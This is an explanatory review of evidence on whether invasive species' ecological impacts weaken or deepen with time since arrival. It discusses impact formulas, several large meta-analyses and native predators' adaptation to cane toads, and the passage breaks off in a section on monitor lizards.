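# The decline of invasive species' ecological impact with time since arrival

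## Invasive species, their impact, and time since arrival

An invasive species is a plant, animal or microbe that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, beyond the region where it evolved, and that has since established itself and spread. Examples include zebra mussels in the North American Great Lakes, cane toads in Australia and cheatgrass in the western United States. Such species can eat, poison or crowd out native ones, and some alter the soil, the water or the frequency of fires. Most of what ecologists know about this harm comes from short studies. In some longer records the harm lessens, as it did for native ants in part of Texas within twelve years of the red imported fire ant's arrival, while in others it persists or grows. Whether harm can lessen while the invader stays common is a harder question.

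### Non-native, invasive, impact

A species is non-native wherever people have moved it outside its native range. The term describes only the species' origin. The consequences of most non-native species are unknown. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent breakdown for Germany that lists 97.9% of 1,962 established species as having "unknown impacts".

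The meaning of "invasive" is less settled. *Progress toward understanding the ecological impacts of nonnative species* (Ricciardi, Hoopes and colleagues, 2013) describes two competing definitions. Under the first, an invasive species is any non-native that forms a self-sustaining population and spreads rapidly. The second adds that it must also affect native populations, communities or ecosystems. Policy tends to use the second. The European Union's regulation on invasive alien species, for example, covers non-native species whose introduction or spread threatens or harms biodiversity. Haubrock and colleagues prefer the first, partly because impact assessments are often missing. The first is also better suited to asking whether harm declines. If harm were part of the definition, a species whose harm had faded would no longer count as invasive, and "invasive species stay harmful" would be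 true by definition. "Invasive" here therefore means established and spreading, whatever the effects.

Ricciardi and colleagues define ecological impact as a measurable change that a non-native species makes to the properties of an ecosystem. By this definition, every established non-native species has some impact, which can be an increase or a decrease in what is measured. For example, zebra mussels have an impact both by removing plankton from a lake and by clearing the water so that rooted plants can grow at greater depth. Researchers measure impact on individual native organisms (growth, survival), native populations (numbers), communities (how many species live together, and how evenly their numbers are spread) and ecosystem processes such as nutrient cycling. Researchers who claim that impact has declined have to specify the level, because a native population may recover while the soil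 stays altered. Public attitudes can also change over time. The British regarded the little owl as a threat in the 1930s and birdwatchers cherish it today, but this change is not evidence about the owl's effect on its prey.

Time since invasion, or residence time, is the number of years since the invader arrived, and it varies by location. A species may have reached a country eighty years ago and a particular valley last spring. Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, contrast the core of an invasion, where the population is older and dense, with its advancing front, where it is recent and usually sparse. The animals can also behave differently in the two areas. Round gobies, a fish invading both North America and Europe, are bolder and more mobile at the front. A researcher who applies the date of first arrival in the region to a plot near the front can overestimate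 by decades how long the native species there have been exposed to the invader.

### Range, abundance and the effect of each individual

In 1999 Parker and colleagues proposed a formula that splits an invader's total impact into three parts. Latombe, Catford and colleagues (2022), in *GIRAE*, count the paper among the most cited in invasion science. The formula is

I = R × A × E

where R is the range the invader occupies, A its abundance per unit of area, and E its per-capita effect, the impact of one individual or one unit of biomass.

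Suppose an invasive predator occupies 100 km² at a density of 50 animals per km², and each predator reduces the number of native animals by 0.2. The total impact is 100 × 50 × 0.2 = 1,000 native animals. If the natives become better at hiding and the per-capita effect drops to 0.05, the impact falls to 250, although there are still 5,000 predators. If the predator then doubles both its range and its density, the impact returns to 200 × 100 × 0.05 = 1,000. An ecologist working in a fixed plot would still record an improvement since the start, because the loss per km² has fallen from 10 animals to 5, even though the total loss across the region is the same.

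Total impact can also fall from 1,000 to 250 with no change in the per-capita effect. If disease cuts the predator's density from 50 to 12.5 per km², total impact becomes 100 × 12.5 × 0.2 = 250. Both cases count as attenuation, a fall in impact over time. After a population crash, each surviving predator does as much damage as before, and total damage rises again if the population recovers. If the per-capita effect has fallen instead, there are as many invaders as ever, but each does less damage to the natives. The dispute is about this second case, which researchers can identify only if they count the invaders as well as measure total impact.

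Ecologists know least about E, the per-capita effect. The US National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) describes per-capita effects as harder to define and measure than abundance or range. One species can also have several effects that need separate figures. A zebra mussel, for example, filters food out of the water and builds habitat with its shell. Ricciardi and colleagues point out that, because data are scarce, researchers mostly infer impact from range and abundance. These are poor substitutes, since the dandelion is widespread and abundant without necessarily disrupting ecosystems, while some sparsely distributed invaders have strong local effects. Latombe and colleagues knew of no public datasets with comparable figures on range, abundance and impact for several species at many sites.

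### Impact need not rise in step with numbers

The formula makes impact proportional to abundance: twice the predators, twice the loss. Real relationships often bend. An impact may climb steeply at first and then level off, or stay low until the invader reaches some threshold, or do both in turn. To allow for the first two shapes Latombe and colleagues add exponents to the formula,

I = R^α × A^β × E₀

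where E₀ is the effect at one unit of range and abundance. With β equal to 1 the relation to abundance is proportional, below 1 it flattens as numbers grow, and above 1 it steepens.

The bend in the curve affects any claim about how impact changes over time. Suppose β is 0.5, with R and E₀ both at 1. When abundance grows from 25 to 100, impact rises only from 5 to 10. The effect per animal halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, because more invaders are competing to do the same damage, even though neither species has changed. Someone who divides impact by abundance could mistake this for adaptation by the natives. Comparing an early date fairly with a late one therefore requires holding abundance equal, or at least knowing the shape of the curve.

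Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*, used 1,258 case studies from 201 papers to estimate how impact changes with invader abundance. As invaders became more abundant, native populations declined by 20% on average, with the steepest losses at low invader abundance. Measures of whole communities, such as species richness, declined by 25%, roughly in a straight line. Invaders higher in the food chain than the natives, such as predators and grazers, reduced populations by 44% and community measures by 52%, and both losses were steepest at low invader abundance. Competitors at the same level caused losses of 20% and 28%, and invaders lower in the chain had no consistent effect. A predator may therefore do most of its damage while it is still scarce, and a later fall in its numbers from very high to high may help the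 natives little.

A single invader's impacts can vary with its abundance in different ways. In a mixed-grass prairie, the field study *Intra‐ and Inter‐Specific Ecological Impacts Vary Across a Gradient of Abundance* found that most impacts of the grass *Bothriochloa ischaemum* grew in proportion to its cover, but its effect on legumes appeared somewhere between 1% and 15% cover and stayed the same as cover increased further. By contrast, *Identifying thresholds in the impacts of an invasive groundcover on native vegetation* cites earlier work that found native vine richness drops only once the shrub *Lantana camara* exceeds about 85% cover.

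### Acute and chronic phases

In *Understanding the long-term effects of species invasions* (2006), Strayer, Eviner and colleagues argued that ecologists had neglected time. Earlier work explained an invader's impact by its abundance and its functional distinctiveness, meaning how far traits such as diet, chemical defences and flammability differ from those of the species already present. Because both can change after arrival, the paper proposed time since invasion as a third factor. It also suggested dividing an invasion into an acute phase, just after the species arrives, and a chronic phase, once ecological and evolutionary responses have taken hold.

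An invader's distinctiveness could plausibly give it a high per-capita effect. In *Non-native plants have greater impacts because of differing per-capita effects* (2019), species richness fell more steeply as non-native plants increased than as native plants did, partly because each unit of a non-native plant had a larger effect, which is consistent with this idea. If some of the harm comes from distinctiveness, it could shrink as the invader becomes less distinctive. But Strayer and colleagues did not predict a general decline. They sorted the processes that change impact over time into four classes, which they called somewhat arbitrary, and several of these increase impact.

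An invasive species tends to evolve to suit its new home better, which is expected mostly to increase its numbers or range and therefore its impact. For example, cordgrasses that hybridised after their introduction can colonise previously bare mudflats, which sandpipers can then no longer use.

When an invader's impact declines, the most likely cause is a change in the invaded community. Ducks at Long Point Bay on Lake Erie began to feed on invasive mussels, and their use of the bay rose from 43,200 waterfowl-days in 1986 to 3.6 million in 1997, which cut mussel biomass by 83%. In the formula, this lowers A and leaves E unchanged. After zebra mussels arrived in several North American lakes, the plankton shifted towards cyanobacteria that the mussels cannot eat. This shift moderates the loss of plant biomass, but it makes the impact larger by any measure of which species live in the lake.

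Some changes to the physical environment accumulate and can take decades to show. Leaf litter from the melaleuca tree, for example, is gradually turning Florida wetlands into dry ground. The removal of native species can also have delayed effects. On slopes that have lost their woody plants, the dead roots may hold the soil for decades before heavy erosion begins.

The last class consists of interactions between the invader and outside conditions such as weather, fire and flood. Cheatgrass can raise or lower soil's nitrogen status depending on spring rainfall. A plant that makes a landscape more flammable may seem harmless until the first extreme fire season, and a study that ends before then will miss the plant's main effect.

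Strayer and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how often native communities respond strongly enough to moderate an invasion substantially. They also warned that the acute phase can do permanent damage, such as wiping out a native species locally, which a mild chronic phase would not undo. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has since used a similar distinction in an official assessment of the apple snail. According to its *Guidance to develop specific protection goals options for environmental risk assessment*, EFSA's experts drew up one scenario for 5 years after invasion, when they expected high impact, and another for 30 years, by which time they assumed that a rearranged food web would have restored part of the ecosystem's functioning.

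### Possible courses over time

Haubrock and colleagues sketch six conceptual courses that impact might follow. In four, impact only increases, whether by climbing to a plateau, rising more or less steadily, or staying low through a long lag and then jumping. In the fifth, it fluctuates with the seasons, with droughts or with the invader's own population cycles. Only the sixth shows a lasting decline, which follows a sharp rise. They link this course to boom–bust dynamics, in which a population grows to outbreak levels and then collapses. They do not estimate how common each course is. None of the six specifically represents a per-capita effect that falls while the invader stays abundant.

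The lag between a species' arrival and its spread or peak impact can last decades. An analysis of 197 non-native plants found that species took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive. Killer shrimp, a predatory crustacean, had a lag of about 28 years in Europe before it expanded, and the number of other taxa declined as it became more abundant. The New Zealand mud snail's impact peaked roughly two decades after first detection, according to records from 306 European sites between 1979 and 2020. Data from only the first ten years after detection would not have shown a peak for either animal.

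### How ecologists study change over time

The direct method is a time series, in which researchers return to the same site year after year, ideally starting before the invader arrived, and record both the invader and the native species. A time series shows the order of events, but it is expensive and slow. Lake sediments, tree rings and museum specimens can sometimes extend the record further back.

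A chronosequence lets researchers study change over time without waiting for it. They find sites that the invader reached at different dates, survey them all at about the same time, and use the sites invaded earlier to predict how the others will change. In New Zealand, for instance, ecologists compared plantations of non-native Monterey pine of different ages and found that the number of native plant species under the trees varied with the age of the stand. The method works only if the sites differ in little besides age, so Strayer and colleagues advise caution.

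In a controlled competition experiment, researchers grow a native species with an invader in pots or plots, at densities they choose, and compare it with the same native grown without the invader. Because abundance is fixed, the difference in growth or survival is close to a direct measurement of the invader's per-capita effect. To test whether this effect changes with time since invasion, researchers can expose natives from places with a long history of invasion and natives from places with none to the same invader. Results from pots may not hold in a meadow, where grazers, weather and other species intervene.

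Meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and looks for a pattern across them. Bradley and colleagues did this for abundance, and their estimates of its linear effect did not differ significantly between spatial, temporal and experimental studies. Researchers can do the same for years since invasion, but only with studies that report that number. Strayer and colleagues searched nine journals for the years 2001 to 2005 and found 199 studies of an invader's effects in 185 papers. Most of the studies were brief, few covered more than one point in the course of the invasion, and 40% did not state how long the invader had been there.

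## What the large comparisons show about impact over time

Since 2015, several research teams have gathered enough dated invasions to examine how impact varies with an invasion's age. Their results conflict. In pot experiments, plants from older invasions suppress natives less, and brown trout do less measurable harm a century after release. In the field, however, invasive plants reduce native plant diversity more the longer they have been present, and native invertebrates in European rivers did worse later in an invasion than in its first five years. Part of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things over different periods.

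### Weaker competition from older plant invasions

*Negative competitive effects of invasive plants change with time since invasion* (Iacarella, Mankiewicz and Ricciardi, 2015) came closest to isolating the per-capita effect. The team compiled 26 studies covering 36 invasive species (12 grasses and 24 broad-leaved herbs or shrubs). In these experiments, researchers grew a native plant with and without an invasive one, at set densities, in greenhouse pots or garden plots. For each pairing, the team calculated a log response ratio (LR), the natural logarithm of the native's average biomass with the invader minus the logarithm of its average biomass without it. The ratio is 0 if the invader makes no difference and becomes more negative as the native grows less. They then compared this ratio with the number of years since the invader reached the place where the experimenters collected it.

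Both fitted lines rise towards zero, where t is the time in years:

Grasses: LR = −1.227 + 0.005t

Other plants: LR = −0.722 + 0.001t

Raising e to the power of LR gives a native plant's biomass beside the invader as a share of what it would reach alone. For invasive grasses, the fitted line gives e^−1.227, or 29%, at year 0 and 48% at year 100. For other invasive plants, the share is 49% at year 0 and 54% at year 100. Over a century, the loss from grasses therefore falls from 71% to 52%, still about half of the native's normal biomass. If the grass line continued at the same slope, it would not reach zero effect until about year 245.

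The evidence for separate trends in grasses and in other plants is weaker than the two lines suggest. With time as the only predictor, the decline was statistically significant (p = 0.018). In a model with a separate slope for grasses, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) reached zero both for the slope of the other plants and for the extra steepness of the grasses' slope, so the five-point improvement for herbs and shrubs could easily be due to chance.

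The team also left out 11 of 118 measurements, in which the native grew better with the invader than without it, because none of the original studies had attributed the better growth to the invader. The remaining data describe only cases in which the invader did harm, so the percentages above overstate the average loss. The effect on the slope is harder to guess because it depends on the ages of the omitted invasions. The true decline is steeper than the published one if the omitted cases came mostly from old invasions, and shallower if they came mostly from recent ones.

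Most of the dates are estimates too. The team first assembled 27 studies, then dropped one for its unusually high invader density. Only one of the 27 gave the date of invasion at the collection site. For 18 of them, the team used public databases of plant sightings to map the area each species seemed to occupy each year, and took the first year in which that area enclosed the site. If a plant grew in a valley for thirty years before anyone recorded it, this method underestimates the invasion's age by thirty years.

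The experiments compared invaders from populations of different ages, not natives with different amounts of exposure. In 8 of the 26 studies, the native seeds came from commercial suppliers and had no known history, and the team could not assess whether the natives had met the invader before. The trend therefore cannot show that natives had adapted. It may mean that invaders become weaker competitors over time, or that the species that arrived early differed from those that arrived late, since the comparison is largely between species rather than within them.

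### Brown trout after a century

Arrival dates are better known for species that people released deliberately. *The negative ecological impacts of a globally introduced species decrease with time since introduction* (Závorka et al., 2018) is a meta-analysis of brown trout, chosen because people have introduced it around the world for about 170 years and documented the process well. The harm was significant immediately after introduction but shrank with time, and after more than a century the average impact was no longer significant.

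A non-significant average is one that the data cannot distinguish from zero. This can happen because the harm has disappeared, or because the estimates for old introductions are too few or too scattered to reveal it. The downward trend is better evidence that harm declines than the final non-significant average, and it held across regions, research methods and levels of biological organisation. Because the trend also held in experiments, which normally fix the number of trout, a dwindling trout population is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, harm was greater in experiments than in other studies, and greater for individuals and populations than at other levels.

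Závorka and colleagues could not determine the cause of the decline. They suggest that native organisms responded quickly, by adapting or by going locally extinct. *The impact of trout on galaxiid fishes in New Zealand* reports that trout commonly eliminate non-migratory native fish from streams. Závorka and colleagues also argue that the decline does not justify neglecting invasions. Their result concerns a single predatory fish and does not show that other invaders follow the same course.

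### Deepening losses in fields and forests

The largest of these syntheses, *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite, at least for diversity. It combined 2,223 effect sizes (measurements of impact converted to a common scale) from 775 studies on land. Invasive plants reduced native plant diversity, and more so where they had been resident for longer. By contrast, impacts on the non-living properties of soil tended to weaken with time. These include shifts in soil carbon and nutrients, according to the University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (2025).

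More than three quarters of the 775 studies were about plants, so the result is weak evidence about invasive animals. Thakur and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that striking results are published more often than dull ones. They raise this caution about their finding that invaders increase greenhouse gas emissions, but not about the loss of plant diversity. That loss could deepen over time because each invasive plant does more damage, because the plants become denser, or because the species lost in each decade add to those lost before.

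Fletcher, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Invasive plants negatively impact native, but not exotic, animals*, used 503 observations from 40 field studies. Each observation compared an animal's abundance at invaded and uninvaded sites, or at the most and least invaded sites where the invasion formed a gradient. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of the ordinary variation between samples. Animal abundance fell by 0.002 standard deviations for each additional year since the plant's introduction, or 0.2 over a century. The confidence interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.0037 a year, so the change over a century could be between 0.03 and 0.37.

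This trend is small and fragile. When Fletcher and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 12 studies that had recorded both native and non-native animals, they found no effect of time and no sign that time affected the two groups differently. Twelve studies might be too few to detect such a small trend. The researchers also had no control over how abundant the plants were, because they used only observational studies, and older invasions may be denser.

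Forest inventories include repeated visits to the same place, which these meta-analyses lack. Liu, Scheiner and colleagues (2025), in *Nonnative tree invaders lead to declines in native tree species richness*, used more than 5 million tree measurements made between 1995 and 2023 in 59,177 plots in the eastern United States. Crews return to most plots about every five years. For each set of three consecutive visits, the team identified the non-native trees present by the second and counted how many native species the plot had gained or lost by the third.

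In 720 sets with a non-native tree and no newly arrived native one, plots lost an average of 0.01 native species a year. In 16,277 sets where a native species new to the plot had arrived and no non-native had, plots gained an average of 0.14 a year, not counting the newcomer. This contrast suggests that arrivals in general do not push out the trees already there. After adjusting for the forest's age, region, and initial diversity and biomass, the estimated loss in an average invaded plot was 0.02 to 0.03 species a year. Even the lower, unadjusted figure amounts to one native tree species lost for every ten invaded plots each decade, from an average of about six per plot.

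The total biomass of native trees, by contrast, showed no association with invasion. The species that disappeared were mostly rare, often making up less than 1% of their plot, and had traits similar to those of the surviving natives, so the survivors could make up the lost biomass. Liu, Scheiner and colleagues warn that biomass may not remain stable, since they followed plots for only about five years after invasion. They also acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove that the invaders caused the losses, though the natives that disappeared resembled the invaders more than the survivors did, as competition would predict.

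### A mild start in European rivers

Researchers can compare a community before and after an invasion if monitoring began before the invader arrived. In *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities to biological invasions*, Soto, Macêdo and colleagues (2024) started with 1,816 series of samples of insects, snails, worms and other small bottom-dwelling animals from European rivers. They kept the 224 series with enough samples from before the first non-native species was recorded, from the five years after that record, and from later years. These gave 5,953 effect sizes, again in standard deviations.

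The average effect on natives over the whole period after invasion was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Natives did slightly better in the first five years than before the invasion (0.08, confidence interval 0.035 to 0.126), but slightly worse after that (−0.052, confidence interval −0.099 to −0.005). The team suggests that newcomers may at first be too scarce to do much harm and may even provide extra food or habitat. Researchers who stopped after five years would have classed these invasions as harmless or beneficial.

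Both effects are small. The late one is a twentieth of a standard deviation, and it combines measures that changed by different amounts. In a separate breakdown, the effect on abundance and species number was 0.096 early and −0.106 late, while the effect on the variety of traits among the natives was 0.025 early and −0.191 late. According to the notes to the paper's figures, the late values are relative to the early ones. If they are differences, which would fit the overall result, abundance and species number ended roughly where they had been before the invasion (0.096 − 0.106 = −0.01), and most of the lasting loss would be in the variety of traits (0.025 − 0.191 = −0.166).

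The design has two larger weaknesses. First, the team had no matching set of uninvaded rivers and did not account for pollution, restoration, climate change or invasive fish. If a river was becoming cleaner when the first non-native snail arrived, native insects could have increased for reasons unrelated to the snail, and a later drought could have reversed the gain. Second, the 4,296 effect sizes that measure the abundance of individual native species, which make up most of the total, include only species present both before and after the invasion. A species that vanished completely counts in the figures for species number but not in the abundance figures, so the harm probably looks smaller than it was.

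Five years is also a crude boundary. The team chose it because a longer early period would have left too few series. The killer shrimp had a long lag in Europe, so most of its harm would fall well inside the late period. The New Zealand mud snail's impact rose for about two decades before it declined. Averaging all the years after the fifth would mix the rise with the fall, and could produce a negative late effect even when the impact was already shrinking.

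### Slow spread and misleading dates

Soto's team dated each invasion from the first record in that stretch of river. Many studies have only the date of the first record in the wider region, which can be much earlier than the species' arrival at a particular site. In *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024) estimated this delay for birds, mammals and plants by matching the year of each species' first record in a country, state or island with surveys of individual sites.

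Non-native plants took an estimated 85 years to colonise half the sites in cropland and towns, 134 years in vegetation regrowing after human use, and about 200 years in natural vegetation. Birds took about 75 years in cropland and towns, and more than 205 in natural vegetation. In natural vegetation, the chance of finding a given non-native plant stayed low for over a century and then began to rise faster. Researchers surveyed each site in only one period, so these estimates come from comparing different sites, and they concern presence rather than harm. Still, a plant that has been in a region for 150 years may have only just reached the site where an ecologist is measuring its effects.

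Problems with arrival dates affect the syntheses unequally. Fletcher and colleagues used the most local date they could find, but for many herbaceous plants nobody has recorded when the species reached the site. Random errors in dates usually flatten a fitted trend, so they are unlikely to have created the increase in harm that the team found. Regional dates can also mislead, because a plant may become denser at each site the longer it has been in the region. Harm per site would then rise with regional residence time even if each individual plant did no more damage.

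Slow spread also makes it hard for total regional impact to fall. On the fitted line for grasses, the loss to a neighbouring native falls from 71% to 52% over a century, which is about 73% of its starting value. If impact is proportional to range, as in the formula R × A × E, a 37% increase in range would cancel that decline. A plant that is still colonising natural vegetation after a century could expand its range by far more.

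### The same invader can harm less per head and more in total

The experiments with potted plants and the field surveys are therefore compatible to some extent, because an invader's per-capita effect can fall while its total effect rises. Iacarella and colleagues also gathered the few studies that had tested a single invader's impact across places it had reached at different times. Impact fell with time in the two controlled experiments but rose in five of the six field tests, where the invader's abundance could vary.

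| Invader | What researchers measured | Years since invasion | Impact over time | Invader's abundance over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic mustard | Plant biomass, experiment | 1 to 140 | Fell | Fixed by design |
| Bloody-red shrimp | Zooplankton density, experiment | 3 and 5 | Fell | Fixed by design |
| Bloody-red shrimp | Zooplankton diversity, field | 3 and 5 | Rose | Not measured |
| Giant hogweed | Plant density, field | 11 to 48 | Rose, then fell | Fell |
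| Hybrid cattail | Microbial diversity, field | 13 to 40 | Rose | No change |
| Hybrid cattail | Number of plant species, field | About 10 to 35 | Rose | Rose |
| Round goby | Invertebrate catch, field | About 1 to 3 | Rose | Rose |
| Black-tailed deer | Number of plant species, field | Under 20 and over 50 | Rose | Not measured |

The bloody-red shrimp is a small crustacean that eats zooplankton. In the experiment, shrimp from the older of two populations had a weaker effect on zooplankton, yet zooplankton lost more diversity in waters that the species had occupied for longer. Both invasions were very recent and differed in age by only two years, so the comparison does not show how impact changes over decades.

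Greater abundance can explain only some of these cases, since only two of the six field tests recorded more invaders at older sites. In one of the cattail studies, the impact on soil microbes grew even though the cattails were no more abundant. Iacarella and colleagues suggest that some effects take time to appear and that others accumulate, as when a plant gradually changes the soil. In such a case, dividing the impact at an old site by the number of plants there now would exaggerate each living plant's effect, because plants that died years ago caused part of the damage.

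### Lost species accumulate

Losses of diversity accumulate similarly. A tree species that disappears permanently from a plot will be missing from every later survey, even if the invader never displaces another. The number of species can keep falling while the rate of loss slows. Researchers will then find a growing impact if they count all the native species lost since the invasion began, but a shrinking one if they count only each year's losses.

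The forest data weakly suggest that impact per tonne of invader declines with time. At average biomass, newly established non-native trees (3.1 tonnes per hectare) were associated with a loss of 0.03 native species a year, and those already present at the first of the three visits (8.1 tonnes per hectare) with a loss of 0.02. Dividing loss by biomass gives about 0.010 species a year for each tonne per hectare of new arrivals and about 0.0025 for the longer residents, a fourfold difference. Liu, Scheiner and colleagues do not make this comparison, and rounding alone could change the ratio considerably in either direction. The relation between biomass and loss may also flatten as biomass grows, or the most vulnerable natives may already have gone. Native species were still disappearing in both cases, so the total loss was growing even where each tonne of invader was associated with a smaller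 loss.

Distinguishing effects on processes from effects on diversity helps make sense of Thakur and colleagues' results, in which soil effects weaken while losses of plant diversity deepen. But this pattern is not a general rule. In the eastern US forests, native biomass showed no initial damage from which it could recover. The impact of brown trout declined consistently across levels of biological organisation, so measuring above the level of the individual does not always show deepening losses.

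### What the distinctions leave unexplained

Differences in timescale explain some of the remaining disagreement. The river series span a few decades at most, and the forest study follows plots for about five years after invasion, whereas the trout's average effect stopped being significant only after more than a hundred years. An impact could rise for twenty or thirty years and then fall over the following century, in which case each study would have covered a different part of the curve. The studies of potted plants and of animals fitted a straight line through invasions of all ages, which could not show a rise followed by a fall.

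The trout did not follow that course either. Their impact was significant from the start and then declined. One possible reason is that people released them deliberately, perhaps in numbers large enough to avoid the slow build-up that follows an accidental arrival. Another is that trout are predators, and in Bradley and colleagues' data, damage from predators rose most steeply while they were still scarce. These syntheses did not directly test either explanation.

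The hardest results to reconcile are those for trout and for invasive plants in the field. Both measure harm to natives under real conditions and include old invasions, yet the harm shrinks with time for trout and grows for plants. The difference might lie in the invader, the habitat, or which natives remained to be counted. None of the large comparisons tracks both the invader's abundance and the natives' losses at the same sites for a century, which would distinguish these possibilities. The broad evidence that an invader's per-capita effect falls while it remains common comes mainly from pot and garden experiments, which varied the age of the invader's population but not the natives' experience of the invader.

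## How native species adapt to an invader

If changes in native species lower an invader's per-capita effect, natives that have lived with the invader should cope with it better than members of the same species that have not. Biologists have tested this extensively with the cane toad, a poisonous South American species released in Australia in 1935 to control sugar cane pests. Some snakes, marsupials and lizards in areas with toads are now much less likely to eat them, although toads remain common. But one large lizard has hardly recovered at most sites that toads have occupied for up to 80 years, so a native species can adapt to an invader without regaining its former numbers.

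### Learning, plasticity and evolution

Native species can respond to an invader through learning, plasticity or evolution. An animal learns when experience changes its behaviour, as when a lizard falls ill after eating a small toad and refuses toads from then on. Plasticity is any change that an individual's surroundings produce within its lifetime, such as a tolerance to poison built up through repeated small doses. Learning is strictly a form of plasticity, but biologists often test for it separately. Evolution is a change, from one generation to the next, in how common different versions of genes are in a population.

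Each response can lower E, the per-capita effect. If 6 of every 100 lizards that meet a toad eat it and die, instead of 60, the same number of toads kills a tenth as many lizards.

How long the benefit lasts depends on whether avoidance is learned or evolved. Learned avoidance disappears when the animal dies, so the next generation has to acquire it again, and some young animals may die while learning. Evolved avoidance passes from parents to offspring but usually takes several generations to spread.

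Native species' responses to an invader can look identical in the field even when their causes differ. Lizards near toads may refuse to eat them because they have learned to, because they inherited the tendency, or because toads have already killed the bolder lizards in that generation. If boldness is not heritable, this selection causes no evolution, so the next generation will be just as bold and toads will kill the same share again. To find out whether a difference is inherited, biologists can raise the offspring of exposed and unexposed parents under identical conditions, which is called a common-garden experiment. Any difference that remains is probably inherited.

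### How the toad's poison works

Cane toads secrete bufadienolides, which belong to a group of poisons called cardiotonic steroids. These poisons mainly target the sodium–potassium pump, a protein that moves sodium out of cells and potassium into them (Tobe, Izawa and Inoue-Murayama, 2026, *Molecular Screening for Potential Resistance to Toxic Invasive Prey*). Heart muscle needs this pump to beat regularly, so a large dose can kill. Australia had no native toads, and most of its frog-eating predators had little defence.

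Predators elsewhere have evolved resistance to toad poison through small changes that make their sodium-potassium pump less sensitive to it. Toad-eating reptiles evolved the same pair of changes independently at least four times. Resistance can also impair the pump's normal function. In one group of frogs, two changes greatly increased resistance, and ten others offset the damage those two caused.

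Some Australian predators already had defences against toad poison when cane toads arrived. Phillips, Webb and colleagues (2018) note in *Behavioural responses of an Australian colubrid snake* that, among lineages that arrived recently from Asia, where other toads are common, those resistant to the poison have coped better. A predator's survival alongside cane toads is therefore not enough to show that it has adapted since 1935. Researchers also need to find a difference between exposed and unexposed populations of the same species.

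### Smaller heads and longer bodies in snakes

Snakes swallow their prey whole, so a snake's gape limits the size of the toad it can eat, and therefore the dose of poison. Longer snakes have smaller heads relative to their bodies, so the largest toad they can swallow is smaller relative to their weight and less likely to kill them. Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, predicted that selection by toads would favour snakes with longer bodies and relatively smaller heads.

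They tested this with specimens of four snake species collected over more than 80 years. In two vulnerable species, the red-bellied black snake and the common tree snake, gape shrank and body length grew steadily with time since exposure to toads. The two low-risk species showed no consistent change. If warming or some other general trend had caused these changes, it should probably have affected the low-risk species too. Phillips's thesis, *Evolution and impact of invasive species*, also reports that the rate of change was proportional to the predicted impact of toads on each species.

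Specimens alone cannot show that the decline in head size was genetic. A snake's diet could affect its growth, and toads might kill large-headed snakes in every generation without causing any inherited change. But if toads killed the same share of them in each generation, the average head size should drop once and then stay level. A steady decline over decades fits evolution better.

### Black snakes that refuse toads

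Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, tested the behaviour and physiology of red-bellied black snakes. They offered 24 snakes a freshly killed frog and a freshly killed toad with its main poison glands removed. Twelve of the snakes came from populations that had lived with toads for 40 to 60 years, and 12 came from populations that had never met them. All 24 ate the frog. Six snakes from the unexposed populations also ate the toad, but none from the exposed populations did.

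To measure resistance, the researchers gave 41 snakes a non-lethal dose of poison and recorded how much more slowly they swam. Snakes from exposed populations lost less speed, and the loss was smaller the longer a population had lived with toads.

They then tried to produce the same differences within a snake's lifetime. Sixteen snakes that had never met toads ate a mouse or a lizard laced with 65% of the dose expected to kill half of them. Afterwards they were as willing as before to eat that kind of prey. In a second experiment, four smaller doses over about a month did not increase resistance. In the final test, the dosed snakes lost 42% of their swimming speed, compared with 24% for snakes given water. The difference was not statistically significant, and acquired tolerance would have made the dosed snakes lose less speed, not more.

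Phillips and Shine concluded that both traits had probably evolved in fewer than 23 generations of about three years each. The evidence is stronger for resistance because resistance increased with exposure time. The feeding test compared only two exposed populations with two unexposed ones at least 410 km apart, and the populations may have differed before toads arrived. The learning experiment also used mice and lizards, so a snake might still learn from some cue specific to toads.

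Another possibility is that the snakes evolved to learn better. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports "enhanced avoidance learning" in fish that live alongside cane toads. If better learning is heritable, it can spread through evolution. Each animal would still have to learn from experience, but more of them would succeed.

### Inherited caution in quolls

Breeding experiments provide clearer evidence of inheritance. The northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, has declined rapidly since cane toads arrived, but a few populations survive alongside them. In *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*, researchers raised the offspring of toad-exposed and toad-naive parents in identical environments. The offspring of exposed parents were substantially less likely to eat toads.

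Before its quoll breeding work was published, the University of Melbourne reported the results of tests on 107 offspring. About a third of the young of Queensland descent ate a non-lethal toad leg, compared with 60% of those of Northern Territory descent. Hybrids were as reluctant as pure-bred Queensland quolls. Inherited caution therefore cut the share that ate the leg nearly in half. Learning could protect some of the Queensland young that would still eat a toad, if their first one were too small to kill them.

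Quolls can learn to avoid toxic invasive toads. Conservationists fed them small toads laced with a nausea-inducing chemical, and the quolls that became ill ignored toads afterwards. The team then released trained quolls in Kakadu National Park, and *Avoiding the last supper* (2017) reports that their lineage survived for several generations. Freshwater crocodiles, some populations of which had fallen by more than 70% after eating toads, can learn too. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues put out 2,395 toad carcasses with the poison removed and a nausea-inducing chemical added (*Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, 2024). Wild crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken.

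### Two monitor lizards with different fates

Monitor lizards are large predators that tear their prey apart, so a smaller head would not protect them from toads the way it protects snakes. In *Choose your meals carefully*, Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020) offered toad legs and harmless food to wild lizards of two species at 41 sites. Toads had not yet reached some sites and had occupied others for up to 84 years.

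Sixty percent of the lizards ate the toad leg at sites without toads. None did at invaded sites, whether the toads had arrived recently or long ago, although nearly all the lizards there took the harmless food.

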